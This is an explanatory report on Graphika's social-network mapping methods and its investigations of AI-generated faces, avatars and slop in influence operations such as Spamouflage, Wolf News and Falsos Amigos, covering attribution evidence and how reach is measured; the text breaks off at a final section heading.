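# Graphika and its reports on AI-generated content in influence operations

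## What Graphika is and how it maps online networks

Graphika is a New York company that maps how social media accounts connect to one another. It uses those maps to investigate influence operations, which in this report means organised attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are. John Kelly, a computational social scientist with a doctorate in communications from Columbia University, founded the company in 2013. He was still chief executive in December 2018, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The IRA and Political Polarization in the United States* (2018). He is now executive chairman, and Graphika's *The Team* lists Guyte McCord as chief executive.

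The firm sells its analysis to companies and governments, but most outsiders know it through its published investigations. Graphika's *Reports & White Papers* lists dozens published since 2019, including several on the pro-China operation Spamouflage and one, from February 2023, on the AI-generated presenters of a made-up outlet called Wolf News. Throughout this work, "asset" means any account, page, channel or website that an operation uses, and "attribution" means the judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about who runs the operation.

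### Where the method comes from

Kelly developed the technique on blogs, at an earlier company, Morningside Analytics, and as an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. In *Mapping Iran's Online Public*, Kelly and Etling (2008) combined a computed map of the Persian-language blogosphere with content analysis by people and by software. They found that Iranian bloggers included plenty of religious conservatives, although the conventional wisdom was that they were mainly young democrats critical of the regime.

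From 2009, Kelly and Vlad Barash, who both later worked at Graphika, helped lead a Harvard project on the Russian-language internet. According to *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* (Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, 2018), the project found that Russian Twitter was politically mixed in 2010 and 2011, but that accounts loyal to President Putin and the ruling party dominated it by 2013 and 2014.

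In December 2010 Kelly applied for a patent on what he called attentive clustering. In *System and Method for Attentive Clustering and Analytics*, Kelly (2011) reasons that what people choose to link to reflects fairly stable interests and relationships, so authors with similar linking habits probably belong in the same cluster, whatever language they write in. Kelly's proposed uses ranged from targeted advertising to finding experts. According to the patent database TREA, the patent was granted in January 2014.

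### How a network map is made

A map starts from seeds, a handful of accounts that an analyst already has reason to study. *Junk News on Military Affairs and National Security* (Gallacher, Barash and colleagues, 2017), an Oxford and Graphika study of misleading news aimed at American soldiers and veterans, used the Twitter accounts of three websites with reported links to Russian-origin content: Veterans Today, Veterans News Now and South Front. The team collected the 28,467 users who followed and mentioned those accounts over a month in spring 2017. They then trimmed the set with a variant of "k-core reduction", which repeatedly drops accounts that have fewer than a chosen number of ties to the rest, until every remaining account has enough. This left 12,413 users.

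Then the team collected every account that those 12,413 users followed. Two users count as close if they follow the same accounts, even if they have never communicated with each other. *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption over Social Media in the US* (Narayanan, Kollanyi and colleagues, 2018), another study by the same partnership, reports that grouping Twitter users by follows yields much more stable communities than grouping them by retweets or mentions.

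To turn follow lists into distances, Kelly builds a table with a row for each user and a column for each account they might follow. A cell holds 1 if the user follows that account and 0 if not. He then calculates the correlation between each pair of rows and subtracts it from 1. The patent application allows for other measures, and the Oxford studies give their exact formula only in a supplement, so the arithmetic below illustrates the idea but may not match the firm's current software.

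As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the table has 100 columns. Accounts A and B each follow 20 of them and have 12 in common. Chance alone would give them 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 in common. Because the two lists are the same length, the correlation is simply the overlap above chance, divided by the largest overlap above chance that they could have had:

(12 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.5

The distance between A and B is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If account C also follows 20 but shares only 4 with A, its correlation with A is 0 and its distance from A is 1. Two identical lists have a distance of 0.

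A clustering program starts with each account in its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters. In Ward's method, the one Kelly describes, each step makes the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. The mergers form a tree, and someone has to decide where to cut it, with lower cuts giving more and smaller segments. Gallacher and colleagues sorted their 45 segments into eight groups. Finally, software trained on human-labelled examples proposes labels such as "Veterans & Military" or "Russia Focused", and a person checks them.

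The cloud of coloured dots that readers usually see comes from a layout program that pushes all the dots outwards and pulls connected ones together. Gallacher and colleagues noticed that their Conservative Politics group sat between the Russia-focused accounts and the military ones, and suggested that it served as a bridge for information. That may be right, but the group's position shows only that information could have passed through it, not that any did.

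To see how material travels through a network, analysts have to look at the posts. The simplest method is to count how often each group links to the websites in question. In the veterans study, the Veterans & Military group made up 17 percent of the users but supplied about 1 percent of the links to the tracked sites, while Conservative Politics, with 13 percent of the users, supplied 31 percent. The soldiers and veterans were close to this material in the network but shared little of it. Kelly also describes tracking a phrase, a tweet or a tag across clusters over time, which shows which community had it first in the collected data. Another community may have had it earlier, because Twitter's interface gave researchers at most the 3,200 most recent tweets of each user, and the message may have come from another platform.

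### The Senate study

Graphika's best-known early work was on the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a troll farm in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. Facebook, Twitter and Google gave the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence data on accounts they had identified as the IRA's. The committee passed the data to a team from Oxford and Graphika that included Kelly and his colleague Camille François. The team worked for seven months under a non-disclosure agreement.

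Howard and colleagues worked with data from 3,841 Twitter accounts, 81 Facebook pages and 133 Instagram accounts. They found that the IRA had practised on Russians from 2009 before it began tweeting at Americans in 2013. It aimed its political messages mainly at conservatives and African Americans. It encouraged right-wing voters to be more confrontational and urged Black voters to boycott elections or follow the wrong voting procedures. Its output on Facebook and Instagram rose after the 2016 election.

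The study counted just under 31 million shares of the IRA's Facebook posts. Its summary describes this as over 30 million users sharing the IRA's Facebook and Instagram posts, but the study notes that Facebook's data was not enough to work out how many different people were involved.

To map the network, the researchers linked accounts that mentioned each other. The IRA's accounts worked in teams that matched their fake identities, so accounts posing as conservatives, for example, mentioned others posing as conservatives. To measure this, the researchers divided the number of ties within a group by the number expected if accounts were connected at random. The main conservative team scored 9.4 and the German-language accounts 31.2. One smaller conservative group mentioned the main team far more than its own members (scores of 12.0 and 2.1), and the researchers concluded that it served partly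 to amplify the main team.

The evidence that the same people ran opposing teams came not from the map but from Twitter's records of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Howard and colleagues found 89 addresses that had each been used to create two or more accounts. Nine of them had been used to create accounts both in the group posing as Black liberals and in the main conservative team. Outside investigators normally have no access to such records.

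The study is a weaker demonstration of what mapping can do than its fame suggests. The platforms had already decided which accounts were the IRA's, so the map described an operation that others had found. Even with the full list, only 2,648 of the 3,841 accounts were linked to another IRA account by a mention, so a map of those links would have left out nearly a third of the accounts.

### What a map leaves open

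The main difficulty is that people who pretend to have an interest follow the same kinds of accounts as people who really have it. The better the impersonation, the more likely a clustering program is to group the fake account with real ones. Gallacher and colleagues had this problem with their Conservative Politics group, which contained both real American conservatives and accounts they took for trolls or bots. They acknowledged that they could not separate the two precisely.

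Kelly's premise fails at the same point. In his patent application, he treats errors and oddities in linking as local and independent, so that they cancel out in a large map. Paid operators working from the same instructions don't make independent choices. Sometimes their choices are so alike that they stand out as an unnaturally tight cluster, which is useful, but a fan club can also form a tight cluster. Graphika seems to treat coordination as a separate problem, since TREA lists another Kelly patent, which the firm obtained in August 2022, for identifying "markers of coordinated activity".

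The distance between two accounts also depends on the seeds and cut-offs. Accounts A and B, from the earlier example, follow 20 accounts each and share 12. If different seeds and cut-offs had produced a table of only 30 columns, with all of their follows still in it, chance alone would predict about 13 in common. The correlation would be about −0.2 and the distance 1.2. The two accounts would go from near neighbours to less similar than unrelated accounts, although neither had changed its behaviour. Trimming the network by k-core reduction also removes accounts with few ties, which can include newly made fakes.

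Finally, analysts can map only the data that platforms make available. The Twitter data in the Oxford studies excluded private and suspended accounts, although the accounts of interest are the ones most likely to be suspended. Even the Senate received incomplete data. Facebook withheld the personal profiles and groups it had found, and Google sent advertisements as images that software could not read, along with videos without their context.

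### From a map to a finding

Analysts therefore use a map mostly to decide where to look, and then add open-source investigation, which uses public material such as archived pages, links between platforms, dates and reused names. One example in the Senate study is Black Matters US, a fake activist group with accounts on at least six platforms. Archived pages showed that its Twitter profile was advertising a Facebook page by May 2016, and the researchers counted 55 links from the Twitter account to that page. On 22 August 2016 the group complained on Twitter that Facebook had shut the page down. A new page called "BM" showed its first activity the next day. The obvious explanation is that the IRA had built a replacement, and Howard and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis.

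In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, François (2019), then Graphika's chief innovation officer, sorts such evidence by three aspects of a deceptive campaign, a scheme now known as the ABC framework. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and conceals it. Behaviour covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. Content is what the posts contain, the only one of the three that any user can inspect. François concedes that the platforms see far more of actors and behaviour than anyone outside does.

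Her example of a 2014 hoax shows that the answers can come years apart. On 11 September that year, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon established that there had been no accident (content). It emerged later that the accounts were working together to fake a local panic (behaviour), and the platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the IRA was responsible (actor).

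Other writers have added categories to the ABC framework. In a piece published by Brookings, Alexandre Alaphilippe proposed adding a D for distribution, and *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect. The lack of a category for effect is a real gap in the original, because an analyst can fill in A, B and C completely without learning whether the posts persuaded anyone or even drew organic engagement, meaning views, comments and shares from real users.

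AI-made material can fall under more than one category in François's framework. She files deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media showing a person doing or saying something that never happened, under content. A GAN face is a photograph of a non-existent person made by a generative adversarial network, an early type of image generator. It mostly serves to make a fake account look real, which is closer to behaviour. An AI avatar is a synthetic presenter that reads out a script the customer has typed. AI slop is low-quality generated content made cheaply and in bulk. The progression is visible in the titles of Graphika's reports, from one in January 2021 on accounts with GAN faces attacking Belgium's 5G policy to one in November 2025 on how slop is "powering influence campaigns".

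A typical report sets out who appears to be behind an operation, what its assets did and whom they targeted, and the subtitle often states most of this. For example, "China-Aligned Network Poses as Grassroots Voices", from May 2025, names an actor and a behaviour. Titles and subtitles can also indicate who found the accounts. Ten of the reports dated between December 2019 and January 2021 name a Facebook takedown in the title or subtitle, which means that Facebook, with its internal records, had already acted against the network.

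Graphika's wording about actors varies in the strength of the link it claims. It has written of "suspected Russian actors", of a "China-aligned" network, of a "Chinese state-linked" operation and, in one case from 2020, of activity "traced to" members of Myanmar's military. In its ordinary sense, "aligned" describes whose interests the posts serve, so it could apply to a sincere volunteer. "Linked" is a claim of some connection to the state, and "traced to" is a claim that the investigators followed the evidence to particular people. "Almost certainly" is a strong judgement of probability, but not a claim of proof. A reader should check whether it applies to the actor, the behaviour or the content, because a video can be almost certainly AI-generated even when it is unclear who ordered it.

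## Identifying AI-generated content and naming the operator

In "Operation FFS: Fake Face Swarm" (Nimmo, Eib and colleagues, December 2019), the researchers could recognise the synthetic content by looking at it, but they needed quite different evidence to name the operator. Graphika wrote the report with the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Facebook had just removed more than 900 pages, groups and accounts from Facebook and Instagram, and both organisations had seen some of them before the removal. Facebook tied the network to The Beauty of Life (TheBL), a media outlet that the report calls "reportedly an offshoot" of Epoch Media Group, the publisher of the Epoch Times. The Daily Beast put the network's following at 55 million.

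Some of the fake accounts had faces generated by a GAN, a pair of programs that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs, until the generator's images pass as real. The generator learns what faces usually look like but has no rule that the two sides of a pair of glasses must match, so the researchers checked glasses, earrings and backgrounds. One group administrator, "Alfonzo Macias", had lopsided glasses and a poorly defined background, and experts at the University of Naples Federico II agreed that a GAN had made the picture.

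The AI Incident Database records 18 likely GAN pictures, while DFRLab (2019) reports dozens of accounts and calls this the first large-scale use of fake faces known to the researchers. According to East Idaho News' *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, the researchers could not determine whether the operators had downloaded the faces from a public website or generated their own.

The faces were evidence that the accounts were fake, but the evidence linking them to TheBL came from their behavior. Many shared almost only TheBL's posts, plus a little content from the Epoch Times. Some were created in batches a few minutes apart, and some posted through an automation tool called Postcron. Many of the groups discussed US politics but had managers in Vietnam.

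All this is good evidence of a coordinated effort to promote TheBL. It is weaker evidence of a link to Epoch Media Group, because any admirer can share Epoch Times articles. The claim of a link rested mainly on the word of Facebook, which could see internal records, and Epoch Media Group denied it, so it was right to qualify the claim with "reportedly".

### Which visual signs still work

Another sign that was easy to test was the position of the eyes, which is the same in every picture from StyleGAN2, the generator behind the website thispersondoesnotexist.com. In *Spamouflage Goes to America*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) made the profile pictures of eight YouTube commenters transparent and laid them on top of one another, and the eyes lined up. One portrait might have its eyes in that position by accident, so the test gets stronger with each added account. The researchers warned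 that better generators might soon make it useless.

Some operators hid the signs of a GAN-generated face without using a better generator. During its "Unheard Voice" investigation, Graphika found pictures in which someone had edited a GAN face onto a model's body and placed the result over an unrelated background. This can move the eyes from their usual position in GAN images, and it removes the smeared background.

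Meta told NPR that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed in 2022 used GAN faces, as LAist reported. Ben Nimmo, who had left Graphika for Meta by then, suggested that operations use these faces because a person who doesn't exist can't complain and nobody can find an original photograph.

Images from newer generators lack most of the old signs. Diffusion models start from random noise and clean it up step by step, guided by a written prompt. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) found that one of them, Midjourney, could draw symmetrical glasses and believable backgrounds, and that diffusion models had mostly stopped making errors in clothing. Users can also choose the pose and framing, so investigators can no longer expect the eyes to line up.

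In May 2025, DFRLab still found malformed hands, misspelled text, inconsistent fabric patterns, and skin and lighting that look too perfect in AI-generated images. It saw that image generators were already improving at hands, and real studio portraits also have perfect lighting. Visible errors are still useful evidence that an image is AI-generated, but their absence is now almost no evidence that it is real.

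Similar images across accounts may remain a useful clue for longer than visual errors such as six-fingered hands, and unlike those errors, they can link accounts to one another. Midjourney produces four images at a time, and DFRLab found slightly different versions of the same invented men on several accounts in a campaign by STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. The images did not show who ran the campaign. Meta and OpenAI identified STOIC, and journalists and the watchdog FakeReporter then revealed that an Israeli ministry had paid for the work.

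### Wolf News

In late 2022, Graphika's analysts were following Spamouflage when they noticed two videos from the made-up outlet Wolf News. In one, a male presenter, who according to Hong Kong Free Press called himself Alex, attacked the US government's record on gun violence. In the other, a woman spoke about the importance of cooperation between China and the United States. The stock footage and robotic English voice-overs were typical of Spamouflage, but the presenters were new.

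The analysts first thought the two people were paid actors. This was a sensible guess because an unconnected operation in Pakistan had used commercial script readers for fake news reports. According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, they changed their minds after running a reverse image search. It found the same two faces in promotional videos unrelated to China, in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar.

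Working actors also appear in unrelated advertisements, so the repeated faces alone did not rule out the first guess. But both presenters also appeared, under the names "Anna" and "Jason", in the catalogue of stock avatars on the website of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI video software. Based on this match, Graphika concluded that the footage was "almost certainly" made with Synthesia's product.

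A catalogue search would work even on a perfectly realistic avatar, but only if the operator chose a stock face. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* notes that Synthesia's customers could also have avatars made of themselves, and the search would not find those.

Subscriptions to the software started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make. Graphika thought this speed and low cost were the main attraction for Spamouflage, because the results were poor. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and no video had more than 300 views. Almost anyone could afford the software, so using it is not evidence that an operator has a government's resources.

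Synthesia's website said that the company screened all content and did not tolerate political material. After the report came out, its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, told the New York Times that the company took full responsibility and had banned the subscribers behind Wolf News. The ban is useful corroboration because it means Synthesia accepted that the videos came from its service. A vendor can also have a record of who paid, which outside investigators lack. In a submission to the British regulator Ofcom, Synthesia wrote that it intended to add "Know Your Customer" checks, which verify clients' identities.

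Within weeks, Graphika saw unidentified actors use the same software to make videos supporting Burkina Faso's military government. Synthesia confirmed that its technology was used, according to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*. The presenter "Anna" appeared in both campaigns, so anyone who attributed the videos by her face would have blamed Spamouflage for both.

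The attribution of Wolf News therefore rests on the accounts that promoted the videos. The report documents the avatars step by step but mostly just states that the accounts belonged to Spamouflage. In other cases, such as its "Pundit by Prompt" report, Graphika has not identified an operator.

Press coverage also broadened Graphika's claim. Graphika wrote that this was the first time it had observed a state-aligned operation using video of AI-generated fictitious people, but Hong Kong Free Press called the videos "first-of-their-kind". Other operations may have used such video earlier without Graphika noticing, and Graphika's claim excludes deepfakes of real people, which it had already come across.

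### How Spamouflage became a "state-linked" operation

Graphika at first doubted that a state was behind Spamouflage. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, started from tweets that Twitter had published after removing a network it linked to the Chinese state. Several of the accounts repeatedly shared a YouTube channel called Rumor Shredder, which attacked Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese billionaire. The analysts searched for the titles of its videos and found more channels reposting them, then followed the links to Twitter and Facebook. As the Hong Kong protests grew in 2019, these accounts also began attacking the protesters. They mixed political posts with cats, landscapes and TikTok clips, apparently as camouflage, which gave the network its name.

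Many of the accounts had plainly once belonged to other people. A YouTube channel called Michael Welsh got most of its 796,000 views from episodes of the 1970s British comedy "The Good Life". It stopped posting in 2016 and resumed in June 2019 with a video that supported Hong Kong's extradition law and got 45 views. On Facebook, accounts in the names of young Bangladeshi men began posting in Chinese, and a friend of one of the men asked in Bengali what he had said.

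Because the network was hasty and amateurish, the analysts thought it was probably run by unknown individuals and not backed by a state. In hindsight this was a weak inference, since governments can also pay for poor work.

By the summer of 2020, the network had begun using GAN-generated faces and was making English-language videos against the Trump administration, one of them within 36 hours of a State Department announcement. Nimmo, François and colleagues still wrote that Graphika could not establish a connection to government entities.

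*Spamouflage Breakout* (Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng, 2021), the next report, came closer to naming the operator. It counted more than 1,400 videos in about a year, which suggested significant resources. The network had also begun to reach real users, largely through a few more convincing personas. The most important was "He Jingrun", a Twitter account with a young woman's photograph copied from elsewhere online. China's ambassador to Iran retweeted it 25 times. The researchers found no evidence that the diplomats knew the account was fake, and wrote only that Spamouflage "increasingly resembles a state-aligned propaganda network". That caution was fair, because the retweets are evidence that officials liked the messages, which they would have done whoever wrote them.

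The strongest evidence came from Meta in August 2023. The company removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Rosen (2023) announced that Meta had confirmed for the first time that the activity was one operation, and had linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Nimmo said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that researchers had long suspected that the various clusters, including the AI news anchors, belonged together but had not been able to prove it. He had worked on the case from the start at Graphika before working on it at Meta, which could see things that Graphika could not.

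Meta's threat report described operators spread across China who seemed to get their internet access and content from a central source. *Meta’s Epidemic of Chinese ‘Spamouflage’ Propaganda*, in The American Spectator, reports that their activity followed a working day in China's time zone, with breaks for meals. Both facts would also fit a private contractor. Only Meta's statement that the operators were "associated with" law enforcement points to the state, and outsiders cannot check it as they can check a reverse image search. Meta named no agency (Fortune, 2023), and "associated with" could mean serving officers or people who worked for them.

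### The accounts posing as American voters

A year later, Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) went further and attributed Spamouflage "with high confidence to Chinese state-linked actors". The attribution was based on open-source indicators and assessments from industry partners, so part of the case was other companies' work. The report links to Meta's announcement.

The new finding was a set of 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok posing as Americans or US-focused activists. They reshared one another's posts, along with cartoons and videos that several research groups had independently identified as Spamouflage's. A few accounts made mistakes. A supposed journalism student with "no home in America" posted the Chinese for "water and electricity bill" twice in a row, then deleted it. A supposed anti-war activist shared a link with a Chinese caption that X had very likely added automatically,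 which suggests that the operator had set X or their computer to Chinese.

"Harlan Report", a persona that Graphika treats separately, claimed at different times to be a New York veteran, a 29-year-old Trump supporter and a 31-year-old Florida influencer. The account had deleted a post with a cartoon that Spamouflage had promoted. Its old profile picture was a likely AI avatar that also appeared in a Spamouflage-linked video. Given the case of "Anna", a shared avatar should count as weak evidence of a link unless it is custom-made, but the deleted cartoon is harder to explain as a coincidence.

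Graphika could not say with high confidence that a related TikTok account, Abby News, was part of Spamouflage, although Abby News and Harlan Report sometimes posted the same videos within hours of each other.

On 30 October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, Graphika described three more sets of accounts on X in a sequel, Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2*:

- SpeedySMM, an account with 13,700 followers that posts divisive political content. Graphika judged it the successor to a removed account that it had linked to Spamouflage.
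- Four accounts with Spamouflage histories that amplify "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers.
- Coolture, a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, which went quiet from 2022 to 2024 and now posts pro-China and divisive American content.

Graphika mentions only one AI-generated video, which criticised the democratic process. The attribution is based on older kinds of evidence.

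An account's history is one clue to who runs it. If an account used to attack Guo Wengui and the Falun Gong spiritual movement alongside known Spamouflage accounts, and now discusses American elections, it probably still has the same operators. The clue is weaker when accounts change hands. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reports that Graphika could not determine whether Coolture's owner had sold the account, lost it to hijackers or given it up in some other way. The account's long silence and change of subject are good evidence that it has a new operator, but not of who that operator is.

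Full-width punctuation also turned up in all three sets. A Chinese keyboard can produce commas as wide as a Chinese character, and a Spamouflage video title from 2020 has one in the middle of an English phrase: "riots escalated，Public blamed". An American voter typing on an ordinary English keyboard would be unlikely to produce it. A Chinese speaker in Taipei or California easily could, as could a Japanese typist or anyone who wanted to frame China. The punctuation is therefore evidence of a false identity, but it can't show that the writer is in China or on a government payroll.

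In most of the activity, engagement came mainly from a small group of accounts within each network. SpeedySMM is an exception, because it regularly draws real engagement too. Closed amplification is evidence that someone is trying to make posts look popular, but it does not identify the customer or establish that the person who wrote the posts is involved. Fake accounts can boost a real user, as the 2024 accounts often did. In 2020, some of Spamouflage's amplifiers also advertised bitcoin and online gambling, and the researchers thought the operation might have bought or rented them.

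These three clues are stronger evidence together than separately, but weaker than three independent clues would be. A Chinese-speaking spam business that buys old accounts and sells engagement could produce all three. To attribute the accounts to Spamouflage, an analyst needs more specific evidence, such as Spamouflage's own cartoons or its years-long fixation on Guo. Linking Spamouflage to the Chinese state requires evidence like Meta's.

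Graphika's written attribution, "state-linked", is stronger than "pro-China" but weaker than "run by the Chinese state", which would mean officials direct the work. Its staff have not always kept to this wording. Jack Stubbs, its chief intelligence officer, told the Associated Press in 2024 that Spamouflage was "run by Chinese state actors", and Graphika (2024) repeated the remark on its website. The 2026 report is more careful and distinguishes "Spamouflage-linked accounts" from "inauthentic pro-China accounts". China's embassy in Washington responded that the country "has never and will never interfere" in US elections.

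The 2024 report also defines Graphika's terms. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. "High confidence" means that several trusted sources support a judgement and that Graphika could fully corroborate them; it does not express a probability. In its 2026 summary, Graphika calls SpeedySMM "likely" Spamouflage-linked. If the 2024 definitions still apply, even a reader who is certain that the Chinese state runs Spamouflage should put the chance that this account belongs to the state's operation at no more than about 80 percent.

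## Measuring an operation's audience and effect

The ABC framework leaves out effect, and reports on influence operations mix up several quantities related to it. Output is the posts, videos, accounts and websites that the operation made. Views are the number of times a platform counted someone looking at them. Organic engagement comes only from real users. Most people's concern is changed opinion, which investigators almost never measure because they would have to survey people who saw the posts and similar people who did not.

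Any of these measures can be large while the next is close to zero. The numbers that are easiest to collect are also the easiest to inflate, because operators decide how much they publish and can buy views and likes.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo proposed a way to compare operations without measuring opinion at all. He was Graphika's director of investigations when he discussed it with Brookings, which published it in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, uses only evidence that outsiders can observe and check from the moment of posting. He asks how many platforms and communities an operation has reached, and then who has repeated its claims:

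- Category One: it spreads in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: it spreads in several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media amplify it.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

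The scale is quick to use, and volume alone doesn't raise a rating, since a thousand ignored posts stay at the bottom. But a category can depend on a single event. The Chinese ambassador's retweets of "He Jingrun" alone arguably put Spamouflage in Category Five. A call for violence counts as Category Six even if hardly anybody sees it, so the top category partly measures danger.

The scale also works better for operations meant to go viral than for others. A 2026 paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, cites a service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which fake personas promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic said operations like this call for new measures based on building relationships and joining communities. A persona trusted by fifty people in a local group might matter a good deal even if it stays in Category One.

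### Two very different view counts

Wolf News videos appeared on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but Graphika found none with more than 300 views, and some of those views may have come from the operation's own fake personas. This puts Wolf News in Category Two at most, and even that requires a community of real users who picked it up. Newspapers later wrote about it, but only to expose it, and it would be unreasonable to count that coverage as a breakout.

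In December 2023, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, exposed Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels. The channels published video essays with AI-generated voiceovers, many arguing that China was winning the technology race with the United States. According to ASPI's *Shadow Play* (2023), they had published more than 4,500 videos and attracted just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The videos averaged nearly 27,000 views each, about ninety times the maximum for a Wolf News video.

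Graphika's analysts later judged that the videos had failed to gain organic engagement. Some had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from inauthentic accounts. ASPI had seen signs of a genuine audience in the comments, but it said that only further research by YouTube could establish whether the views were real, artificial or a mixture.

ASPI's caution seems right. Plenty of people watch videos without commenting, so an empty comment section is weak evidence that nobody watched. Fake comments are better evidence of manipulation, but an operator can buy comments for a video that also has real viewers. ASPI also found that one of the network's claims, that Iran had switched on a Chinese-provided satellite navigation system, gained traction on X and other platforms within hours of appearing on YouTube. If real users spread it, Shadow Play was at least in Category Two, however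 many of the 120 million views were genuine.

### "Cheap Tricks"

In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that language models would bring more actors into influence operations and make campaigns larger, more persuasive and harder to discover. Nearly three years later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, compared such expectations with nine case studies, some of them from Graphika's own work and some from other investigators. They used the ABC framework to sort the cases by the feature that each illustrates best:

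- Actor: Doppelgänger, which copied the websites of outlets such as the Washington Post and Fox News; CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake local news sites; and Spamouflage.
- Behaviour: Falsos Amigos, Shadow Play and Sneer Review, an operation that used ChatGPT to write short posts and the comments on them.
- Content: the pro-Russian campaigns Operation Overload and Operation Undercut, and a set of YouTube channels on which imitations of Oprah Winfrey, Barack Obama and others discuss India's rise.

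Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI had made these operations faster and larger. CopyCop alone set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Quality stayed low, with broken text, stiff presenters and, in CopyCop's case, AI prompts left in published articles. Judging by public engagement figures, the campaigns had little success reaching real users. They concluded that earlier expectations of sophisticated and convincing operations were "largely overstated". Graphika sells threat monitoring, so this finding does not obviously serve its commercial interest.

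The evidence on speed and scale is good, because websites are easy to count. The evidence on reach is reasonable for most of these nine cases, but much weaker for AI-enabled operations in general, because every case had already been caught and publicly documented. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe their cases as a representative sample of documented operations, and note that the way these campaigns distribute material makes them easy for researchers to spot. A careful operation with fluent text and believable personas would be more likely to reach people and less likely to be in the sample.

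Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles users and tailors messages to them. Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign of that kind, but an investigator who relies on visible mistakes would expect to see little of such a campaign even if it existed.

The study also has no comparison group. Spamouflage struggled to attract viewers before it used any AI, so its later failures are weak evidence about what AI adds. Its most successful period, around 2020, owed much to "He Jingrun", a persona that did not need an AI-generated face.

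Even within the sample, investigators disagree about one operation, CopyCop. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with its posts as minimal, but they also report that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, thought the operation had achieved very high visibility. The VIGINUM document they link to is a technical report on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that has since provided some of the best evidence against the view that such operations have little impact.

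### Falsos Amigos

Graphika documented Falsos Amigos most fully of the nine cases. Its August 2025 report, *Falsos Amigos*, describes 11 website domains and 16 social media accounts that presented themselves as news outlets. Ten of the sites were active. They took English articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and published AI-written summaries or translations in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, with the same date and time as the originals.

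The operators left traces of the prompts they used to generate logos in the source code of several sites, and one prompt mentioned "children aged 8-16". Some thumbnails still carried the CGTN logo, and every article had a reference box that linked to the CGTN original, so readers could trace the source. Graphika judged that the operators were very likely in China. It did not attribute the network to a specific actor, although one site's security certificate named a state-owned company that CGTN had helped to set up.

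The active Facebook pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers each, but most of their posts received almost no likes, shares or comments. The accounts on other platforms had only dozens of followers. On one Facebook page, Actu Méridien, two posts from March and April 2025 received 1,400 and 2,000 likes, but from the last week of April each post got exactly one like. Graphika took this as a sign of artificial amplification. That is the most likely explanation, but at least three of the network's pages also ran Facebook ads, and a paid promotion that ended in April could have had a similar effect.

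Some of the network's posts on X appeared among the top search results for China-related topics, close to official Chinese accounts. They got almost no engagement, but counting likes would miss anyone who found the posts through search and only read them. Graphika gives no visitor numbers for the websites. Its finding that the social media accounts had no organic traction is well supported, but the sites could have had readers who arrived another way.

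### Channels that did find viewers

In July 2026, Graphika described AI-generated political commentary that people were clearly watching. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) found over 300 assets, mostly in English and Spanish, on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. More than 150 of them used a recurring cast of invented experts to talk about geopolitics, finance, gold and silver. About 140 others were YouTube channels with deepfakes of real commentators, including the television presenter Rachel Maddow and the retired US colonel Douglas Macgregor.

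These channels gained views and subscribers even though YouTube labelled most of the videos as AI-generated or altered. Some subscribers left comments and questions for the presenters. One invented expert appeared on 154 channels, and users noticed the character often enough to turn it into a meme.

It is less clear that this was an influence operation. Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, although anti-Western and pro-China themes recurred. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the assets were linked. They thought the assets probably shared production tools and an amplification strategy, and that some might exist to make money from views. A single network could produce this pattern, but so could a few hundred unconnected people copying a profitable format. YouTube had removed over 200 of the channels by the time of publication, for reasons that included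 breaches of its terms of service and community guidelines. The removals don't show whether the channels were an influence operation, because spam breaks those rules whether or not it is part of one.

In "Pundit by Prompt", many viewers watched commentary that was labeled as AI-generated, so it is hard to argue that such commentary fails because viewers can tell it is artificial. Someone paid by the view has a strong reason to learn what people want to watch, unlike a propagandist paid by the post.

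### Misuse with willing customers

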